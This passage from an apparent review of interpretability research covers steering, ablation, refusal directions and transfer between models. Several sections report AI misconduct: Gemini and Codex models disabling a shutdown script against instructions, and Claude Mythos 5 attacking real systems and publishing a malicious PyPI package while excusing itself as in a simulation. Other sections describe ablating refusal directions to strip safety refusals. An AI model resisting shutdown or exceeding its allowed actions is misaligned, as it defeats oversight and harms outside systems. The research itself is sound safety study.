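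In real models, the method reduced misaligned answers tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were trained on. Models trained on insecure code still wrote it, but were much less likely to give malicious answers elsewhere. Nadaf's experiment had left open whether a model can learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one. The insecure-code result shows that it largely can, at least with that data and those directions.

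Casademunt and colleagues report that the method can also help when a misleading clue appears in every training example. More such data could not teach a model to ignore the clue, because relying on it always gives the right answer. However, someone has to recognise the unwanted concept and find directions that capture it. An earlier version of the work, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), used SAE latents for this. It succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios on a task where models had to learn which of two multiple-choice questions to answer.

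The method is a demanding test of researchers' predictions, because they choose the concepts without using examples of the behaviour they want to prevent. When it succeeds, they have correctly identified a concept that the model would otherwise have used to generalise, but they still don't know why training would have favoured it.

### What does reasoning training add?

Another project asked what a model learns when developers train it to reason in writing. It began from curiosity, not from a failure, so it is weaker evidence about what applied work can achieve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Venhoff and Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model on text that the reasoning model had written. For every token, they calculated how far the two models' predictions differed:

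KL = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the reasoning model's probability for a token and q is the base model's. If the two agree for every token, the result is 0. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.5, the base model gives it 0.01, and both models give the remaining probability to the same other token, the result is about 1.6.

The base model and the reasoning model mostly agreed. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with a word like "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check or change its approach. After that word, the base model could continue reasonably well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but had not learned when to do so.

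To test this, the researchers built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text while the reasoning model monitored it and occasionally triggered a steering vector that made the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage over the base model. This is good evidence that the base model already had a useful skill that it rarely used by itself.

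This result is weaker evidence that reasoning training teaches a model only when to take steps such as backtracking. To decide when to backtrack, the reasoning model may need to notice that a step is wrong, and that could require much of what it learned in training. Applying the same steering vector equally often but at random moments would help show how much the hybrid depends on that judgement.

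### Gemini and the shutdown script

Some failures can be diagnosed without evidence from inside the model. In a Google DeepMind study, also described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems on a computer. A message warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, and seemed to be trying to preserve itself.

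The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about its instructions. It could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. A model with a strong drive to keep running should have continued to resist, so the result supports the simpler explanation that the model was confused.

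The explanation did not hold for every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's researchers suggest that models specialised for coding may treat the script as a puzzle, but they could not examine those models. The same behaviour can apparently have different causes in different models, so a correct diagnosis of one may not apply to another.

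### What internal evidence added to an incident investigation

Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead investigators. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The exercises were meant to run without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In their reasoning, the models often described the internet as simulated, and Anthropic concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed this.

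In September, Anthropic revised that diagnosis and acknowledged relying too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Investigators now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue.

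Most of the evidence for this came from the model's behaviour. The investigators showed the results of its actions, one at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had reached that judgment after only 1% of its actions. Some of this gap could be reasonable, because the model had seen an earlier statement that it was offline and the copies had not.

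Replaying the incident with altered evidence gave a clearer result. Strengthening the signs of a real network just before the model committed to the upload raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. So its stated belief could not have been the main thing controlling its behaviour, except when the evidence was unambiguous.

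The investigators then looked for unspoken doubts using NLAs and a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. When the model described its environment as simulated, the lens detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model mentioned a simulation, NLA descriptions suggested that the environment was real.

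Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive and says it only weakly suggests that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. NLAs can produce false descriptions, and the 44 cases out of 234 are hard to interpret without knowing how often NLAs would wrongly describe a simulation as real. Some descriptions characterised the model as "building a justification for continuing", but that may just summarise the argument it was writing at the time. The internal evidence therefore agreed with a diagnosis that the replays already supported more strongly.

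Anthropic searched for a root cause by examining training records and training the model further. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated, which was true in training. Such episodes became less common as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have consistently encouraged this behavior. Anthropic also gave a version of Mythos 5 from partway through training more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, including accepting that a task is impossible. The resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

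This suggests a fix, but it leaves much of the failure unexplained. The older Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5 on biased reasoning, yet it took severely harmful actions in only 22% of simulated versions of the exercise, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Biased reasoning alone cannot explain the difference, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

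## Does steering or ablating a behaviour show that it is understood?

In much of the evidence so far, researchers find a direction or feature, add or remove it, and see the model's behaviour change as they expected. This has worked for refusal, malicious personas and awareness of being tested. These results show that the direction or feature can affect the behaviour. Whether they also show that the researchers understand the behaviour depends on which other explanations fit the same results.

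### The case for yes

A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the underlying idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, built a theory of explanation on this idea. In this theory, explaining an outcome means knowing how it would have differed if something had changed its causes. The relationship between cause and outcome must also be invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some range of changes.

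If Woodward is right, a successful steering experiment gives us explanatory knowledge as well as a tool. A probe may be like the barometer, since it can detect information that the model never uses. Steering rules out that possibility when it changes the behaviour. A surprising result is also stronger evidence. Few people would have guessed that adding one vector could make a chat model refuse to discuss the benefits of yoga, so when it did, that was strong evidence that the vector has something to do with refusal.

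But this support goes to every explanation that predicted the result, and there may be several.

### Two models that steering cannot tell apart

Suppose two small models flag suspicious emails. Let x₁ be 1 if the sender asks for money and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the email contains a strange link and 0 otherwise. Each model computes an internal variable d and flags the email when d is 1.

Model A: d = x₁

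Model B: d = 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise

| Email | Normal d in A | Normal d in B | Either model with d set to 0 | Either model with d set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Asks for money | 1 | 1 | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Asks for money and has a link | 1 | 1 | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Has a link only | 0 | 1 | Not flagged | Flagged |

A researcher who calls d the "asks for money" variable will find that removing it stops the flagging and adding it causes flagging. Both results are the same in A and B for every email, because setting d by hand disconnects it from whatever normally determines it. The experiment tests how d affects the output, but it can't test the label, which is a claim about what d responds to.

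More steering doesn't help the researcher tell A from B. Suppose the researcher begins with a 60% belief that d does nothing and divides the other 40% equally between A and B. If d did nothing, the experiment would have had a 1% chance of success. After it succeeds, the probability that d controls flagging is over 98%, but A and B are still equally likely. To distinguish them, the researcher has to see what the model does, without intervention, with an email that contains a link but no request for money.

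In model B, a developer who removes d to let charity appeals through will also let the strange links through. Similarly, the vectors that reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested may also have made it less careful.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to refusal. Finding activations that predict refusal shows only that they contain information about it. If changing them changes the refusal rate, that shows the intervention works under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks. A claim about what would have made the model refuse one particular prompt needs further evidence. The paper compares the problem to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and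 can be told apart only with a magnet.

### Editing facts where they are not stored

Real models showed a gap between control and explanation as early as 2023. Researchers had developed a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the model forget the answer. They then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the answer's probability returns:

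tracing effect = (P restored − P noised) / (P original − P noised)

In this example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.462, the tracing effect at those layers would be 0.5. ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, edits a layer chosen using the average tracing results. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were in that layer.

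Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for each of 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. If editing works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, it should work best where the tracing effect is largest. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

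ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Layer choice then explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do, so an edit in one layer can override information from others. They don't reject causal tracing, which may correctly show where the model carries a fact even if it doesn't show where a developer can best change it. In many earlier studies, researchers had used successful edits to confirm that they had found the right component, but this is weak evidence if edits succeed nearly everywhere.

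### Dormant pathways

An intervention can even work through a part of the model that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The number h₁ changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The number h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0, so only h₃ carries the signal. For an input of 1, h is (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5, it is (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 but replaces the part of h along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from the run on 5. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

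The network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, even though h₃ hasn't changed. The replacement used the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, a pathway that is dormant whenever the network runs normally. From the network's behaviour, the researcher might wrongly conclude that (1, 1, 0) is where it represents the input.

To look for this in a language model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for the direction that encodes which name came first. They then replaced activations with those from a sentence that had the names in the opposite order, and measured how much this reduced the margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one. A reduction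 of more than 100% means that the model, on average, scored the wrong name higher.

| What they replaced | In one MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Only the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, replacing one direction removed almost half of the preference, while replacing everything, including that direction, slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of it that, like h₁ in the tiny network, cannot influence later layers. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after setting the layer's weights to random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks.

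The result may also explain what Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues showed that a fact edit like ROME's is roughly equivalent to intervening on one direction, so the edit can also work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including several developers of DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the check for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, h₃ is clearly the right answer, but taking out the disconnected part of its direction removes 80% of the effect. They also argued that the MLP result was too weak to mislead anyone, because replacing the direction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases. In another experiment, Makelov's group had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which invites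 overfitting. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported examples of dormant pathways as discoveries about the model's structure.

Their objection to the check is sound, and Makelov's group had already noted that the labels in the tiny network are somewhat artificial. The 4.2% figure is less decisive. Models often combine several components that each supply part of a signal, so one that shifts the preference by nearly half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. A dormant pathway may also be real, but finding one shows what the model could do, and the researcher wanted to know what it does. Geiger later co-authored the published version of Makelov's paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

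### How common is the problem?

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tested this on a much larger scale. They compared the effects of replacing a learned direction and replacing the whole activation at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and position in six small language models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them (90%). For example, when one model judged a film review, replacing the whole activation at one verb moved the judgement by 9% of the effect of switching the entire review. Replacing a single learned direction there moved it by 86%.

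Part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole when the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. If one part moves the output by 5 and the rest moves it by −4, the whole moves it by only 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that effects add up approximately like this for small changes. Standard DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it selects the first part. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. Much of the excess also depended on attention, because a learned direction can make later tokens attend to a position they would normally ignore.

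These results affect some of the evidence on refusal more than the rest. Difference-in-means directions are not trained for their effect, and in most of the tasks they had about 0.88 times the effect of the whole activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found their refusal directions by gradient descent, so there is more reason to suspect that training produced part of the effect. But Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only the replacement of activations, so we can't tell from their results how large the problem is for steering or ablation.

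### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect set of interventions can fail to identify the mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combining the results.

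The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations. They then started with two candidate algorithms instead and looked for neurons that could implement the intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect only if swapping the neurons' values between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

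Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it places few constraints on an explanation. A language model handles an enormous variety of text, which may rule out many alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to such models. But nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so a researcher who finds one that passes the tests usually doesn't know how many others would also pass.

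### Control can be unreliable

The interventions discussed so far worked. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined how consistently steering works. They extracted difference-in-means vectors for 40 traits and behaviours in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each multiple-choice question, they added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the model's preference for the answer that showed the trait. A positive slope means steering worked as intended.

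For several of the behaviours, the slope was negative on almost half the questions, meaning the vector pushed the model the wrong way, which an average would have hidden. Some vectors also worked better when the intended answer was labelled "A" or was "Yes", although the researchers had balanced the labels in the data used to extract them, so these vectors evidently contained something besides the trait they were named after. Most vectors also worked on prompts with different instructions, but less well on average.

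Both models are now old, but the cause of the inconsistency is not specific to them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the differences between the examples in each pair point in similar directions, which researchers can check before they steer. Suppose two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), and the cosine similarities are only 0.32. Subtracting the means produces a vector in both cases, but in the second case its direction is far from that of either difference.

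### Control without looking inside

Developers can also control a model without knowing anything about its activations. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers, using hundreds of concepts. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

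score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means at both steering and detecting concepts.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly reversed the earlier negative conclusion about SAEs. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering came close on the same benchmark to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. So some of the earlier failure came from how researchers picked and described features, not from the features themselves.

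The result for prompting matters more to the link between control and understanding. Anyone can make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge by asking it to in a prompt, without any theory of how the model represents bridges. Success at control is therefore not enough to show understanding; if it were, prompt writers would understand these models best. Understanding does not guarantee control either, because an accurate account of a mechanism may not offer any convenient way to change it.

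### When ablation seems to do nothing

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Suppose one component normally adds 4 to the score of the right answer and a later one adds nothing, but the later one adds 3 when the first is ablated. Ablating the first then lowers the score by only 1, so a researcher who used that drop to measure its contribution would get a quarter of the true value.

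*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, for individual attention heads in Pythia 1B over a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied from case to case. When a behaviour survives an ablation, the ablated component may play no part in it, or another component may have taken over. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure whether the answer changes and how later components change.

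### What makes the inference stronger

The simplest control is to repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance may change behaviour. But the model may hardly use a random direction, which was a weakness of the random subspaces in Nadaf's persona experiment. A better control would be a direction along which the activations normally vary about as much as they do along the tested direction. For learned directions, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation at the same place, which takes only a few extra runs of the model.

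Controls of this kind show that the direction is special, but not what it represents. To find out what it represents, researchers need cases where the rival explanations predict different results, like the email with only a link. Zhao and colleagues created such a case for refusal by asking models whether a request could cause harm. It helps to test a behaviour that wasn't used to find the direction, because a search can fit incidental features of its examples.

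Researchers can also check what the intervention leaves unchanged. If a direction represents only a request for money, removing it should not affect how the model treats links. This check is weaker when they chose the direction for its lack of side effects, as Arditi and colleagues partly did.

Makelov and colleagues went further with the direction they considered genuine. They found that the attention heads that earlier work had identified as producing the name-order signal did write to this direction. They also calculated which direction would most affect the heads that read the signal. Its cosine with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. This connected the learned direction to its normal causes and effects, which steering alone cannot do. The same analysis would distinguish model A from model B, because it would show whether links feed into d.

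Finally, the researcher should predict a specific behaviour. "Suppressing the deception feature will make the model less deceptive" is hard to test if the researcher decides afterwards what counts as deception. "The model will tell the user that the file is missing" could clearly turn out false. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes falsifiability part of its definition of the field. The study of harm pressure in Claude met this standard with the prediction that making a wrong answer look harmful would lead the model to choose the right one.

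### Is partial understanding enough?

Few applied studies pass all these checks, and some researchers would say that they don't have to. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what they care about. On this view, having several explanations is not a serious problem. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists don't take this as a failure to understand how planets move.

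The comparison works only when the rival explanations make the same predictions. Models A and B predict the same result for every steering experiment but different results for emails with links, so someone who can't choose between them will eventually make a wrong prediction if such emails arrive. If none do, a developer gains nothing by working out which model is right.

Joshi and colleagues take a similar view of pragmatic interpretability. They accept judging a method by its success on a practical test, but they want researchers to state the conditions under which that success should carry over. This is easy for some purposes. For example, a developer who wants a model to stop refusing harmless medical questions can collect such questions, apply the intervention and count the refusals.

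Checking the result of steering or ablation is much harder when the purpose is to find out how a model behaves while it believes that nobody is testing it, because any experiment that could confirm the answer is another test, which the model may recognise. Researchers can try the method on models they have trained to behave differently in tests, but to trust it on a new model, they need a reason to think the new model uses the same mechanism.

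## Do the findings hold in other models?

Most of the experiments described so far used one model or a few small ones. When researchers say that a finding holds in another model, they may mean that the method, the object or the claim transfers. The **method** transfers if the same procedure finds something useful in the second model. The **object** transfers if a vector from the first model still works once researchers convert it to fit the second. The **claim** transfers if the same explanation is true of both models.

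In the two models that flag suspicious emails, the variable d responds only to requests for money in model A but also to strange links in model B. A search for a variable that controls flagging would find d in both models, and copying its value from A into B would make B flag exactly the emails that A flags. The method and the variable therefore both transfer, but the claim that d stands for a request for money is true only of A.

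Arditi and colleagues found a working refusal direction in each of thirteen models. So their method works across these models, but refusal may not depend on the same things in all of them.

### What refusal depends on in four models

A model might refuse because of everything it represents about right and wrong, or only because something in the request signals harm. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this in OLMo-3 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The first step was to find directions that separate morally loaded texts from neutral ones. The main experiment then used pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. Swapping activations between the two requests changes the signal for refusal, and the swap can also be limited to k moral directions:

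share of the effect = (change from swapping k directions) / (change from swapping everything)

If refusal depends on broad moral knowledge, this share should keep growing as k increases. In OLMo-3, it soon stopped growing for refusal, but not for the model's judgements of right and wrong:

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
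| 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 46% |
| 8 | 22% | 59% |
| 16 | 24% | 66% |

Swapping a single harm direction produced 33% of the effect on refusal. A cue for harm therefore explains at least as much of the effect as the sixteen moral directions do, but two thirds remains unexplained. The contrast between refusal and judgement is also uncertain, because the study used only 42 pairs. The one difference it tested statistically was 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −7 to 39.

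The same explanation did not fit every model. In Llama, the moral directions produced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. The harm direction alone produced 59% of the effect on refusal, so refusal in Llama seems to draw on broad moral content. But the contrast with OLMo-3 is smaller than the table suggests, because OLMo-3's figures were 43% and 53% at the layer used for Llama. In Qwen, refusal depended on more than the cue for harm, but 19 pairs were too few to establish how much more. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the swaps on GPT-OSS-20B. That model's refusal direction was more similar to the harm direction than to other moral content, but this is only a correlation.

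The swaps largely rule out that refusal works the same way in OLMo-3 and Qwen, since the pattern found in OLMo-3 appeared in fewer than 1% of the statistical resamples for Qwen. Ablating one direction did not reveal this difference, because it removed all refusals of harmful test requests in both models. Before the ablation, OLMo-3 had refused 57.5% of those requests and Qwen had refused 100%.

Ablation did not fully succeed in two models. In Llama, refusals fell only from 90% to 47.5%, and accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75% to 60%. Ablating random directions left that accuracy at about 75%. We would expect this pattern if Llama's refusals draw on the same knowledge as its moral judgements. In GPT-OSS-20B, no single direction removed refusal on held-out requests while keeping the text coherent. The best direction reversed 4% of refusals, and another removed most of them only by making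 the text incoherent.

Llama may be an exception because of the form of ablation used. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) ablated a refusal direction more extensively in the same version of Llama and reduced refusals from 98% to 1%. Reblitz-Richardson also found that, out of 100 harmful requests, a different form of ablation made OLMo-3 refuse 33 that it had answered before and answer only 17 that it had refused. A study of whether the method transfers therefore has to specify which intervention it used.

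In all four models, activations at the token where the model is about to answer vary along only about 8 to 15 effective directions, by the measure Costa and Vicente used for personas. Activations at tokens within the request vary along many more. But the four models differ in developer, architecture and training all at once, so this study can't show why refusal depends on different things in different models.

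### From base models to chat models

Comparing a chat model with the base model it came from removes most of those differences. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* did this for several pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the places where the two versions stored facts were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98. A direction for truthfulness from the base model also worked as well in the chat model as the chat model's own. A refusal direction from the base model did not:

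| Direction used in the chat model | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model's own | 1% | 100% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

The results were similar in small Qwen and Gemma models. A version of Llama that had been through only the first stage of chat training was a partial exception. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, although ablating the direction had no effect.

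In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 between the refusal directions of the base and chat models. This is above chance, but it did not increase during the last stage of pretraining. The moral directions changed much less between the two models, with a similarity of about 0.76.

Arditi and colleagues had found that harmful prompts already move a base model's activations along the chat model's refusal direction. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the base model's activations on harmful prompts differ from those on harmless prompts by (1, 6), and the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0). The cosine between them is only 0.16, yet harmful prompts still lie further along the refusal direction. Adding (1, 6) to the chat model's activations would mostly change the second number, which is unrelated to refusal. The chat model may therefore have inherited only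 a weak precursor, which later training developed into the refusal direction.

Low similarity between two models' refusal directions is weak evidence of a difference if the method gives a different vector each time it is run. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tested this by repeatedly extracting refusal directions from models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Cosine similarities between repeated extractions were above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8. This variation is too small to make identical directions look nearly unrelated.

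### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

An ordinary chat model has to settle whether to refuse before it writes its first word, but a reasoning model can do so at any point in its written reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) examined four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. They had each model write five pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled five answers from each piece. In all four models, answers that followed the same reasoning varied less than answers that followed different reasoning, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

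When the outcome of a prompt depended on the reasoning, the opening sentence often determined that outcome in a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. Reblitz-Richardson found in small tests that changing GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning could reverse its decision in either direction.

All four reasoning models still had refusal directions. Ablating them made the models answer harmful requests more often, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically reduced scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Arditi, who led the original refusal study, also co-wrote this one.

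In GPT-OSS-20B, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation had some effect, while Reblitz-Richardson found almost no effect that left the text coherent. They used different requests and different standards of success, which could account for much of the disagreement. Both studies contradict the idea that one direction cleanly controls refusal in this model.

GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 32 small networks in place of one MLP and uses only four of them for each token. This design is probably not the main reason ablation worked less well, because ablation was also less reliable in the other three reasoning models, which are not mixtures of experts. Safety training may matter more. OpenAI taught GPT-OSS-20B to recall and apply safety rules in its reasoning, so part of what produces a refusal may be in the text it has already written.

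### From one language to another

A single model can also give different results in different languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested 14 languages and found that a refusal direction taken from one language where the model reliably refuses harmful requests also works in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model already answered 25% of harmful test requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, compared with 5% in English.

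These high starting points can make an ineffective direction look effective. After Ivanova ablated the Tajik direction, the model answered 92% of harmful requests in Tajik, exactly as many as before. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining refusals that ablation removes:

(share answered after − share answered before) / (1 − share answered before)

The score for Tajik is 0. Ablating the English direction raised the share of Belarusian requests answered from 24% to 99%, a score of 0.99. The Belarusian direction also worked well in English and Tajik, but only weakly in Bashkir.

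Neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction worked in its own language. In both languages, the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap heavily, so subtracting their averages may not isolate anything the model uses to refuse. However, the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful Belarusian requests answered from 24% to 72%, a score of 0.63, so Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably affects refusal in any language is slightly too strong.

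The earlier claim of universality therefore holds mainly among languages in which safety training has already worked. Other kinds of steering may face a similar limit. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that a steering vector transfers better between languages that the model represents similarly.

### Converting vectors between models

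Two models usually have activations of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same position in the list means different things. To move a vector, researchers run both models on the same texts and fit a conversion:

activation in B ≈ M × (activation in A) + c

Here M is a table of weights and c is a constant vector. If M turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, x₁), the French direction (3, 4) from the first toy model becomes (8, 3) in the second. The constant c drops out because a direction is a difference between activations.

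In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted such conversions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used neutral text so that the conversion could not simply learn the concepts being tested, truthfulness and sentiment. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. If B's own probe scores 0.97 and the converted one scores 0.90, the converted probe keeps 0.40/0.47, or 85%, of the performance above chance.

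Converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the performance of the target model's own probes. Converted steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models may therefore be more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be used to change behaviour. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria the researchers set in advance. The conversions also fitted the test texts worse than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the conversion itself.

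Other studies found similarly mixed results. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models into the 8-billion-parameter version, where most had similar effects. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding vectors in a small model and using them in a larger one, which would reduce the computation needed to study large models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors converted from one model for use in another could make the second model answer in some languages but not others, and they worked less well for formatting instructions.

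The strongest results concern single words. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested the idea that models trained on different data converge on a shared representation of the world. For each word, they calculated the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They compared the arrangement of these vectors across 23 language models from five families. On a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0 and matching ones score 1, models from different families scored 0.78 on average in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced this to 0.002.

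A simple rotation was almost enough to move the vectors between models, achieving 92% of the steering effect of the best conversion of the form M. Researchers can fit a rotation on some words and test it on others. Murphy and Brostow rotated a vector from a Llama model that had only ever processed text into a model that describes images, and the second model then described an elephant in a photograph of a dog.

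This is strong evidence that separately trained models share structure that affects their output. But a vector for "elephant" is closely tied to one word, unlike a tendency such as refusal. Even a perfect conversion of a refusal vector would show only that the second model responds to it. It would not show what normally activates the vector in that model, which is what differed between OLMo-3 and Llama.

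### Does emergent misalignment replicate?

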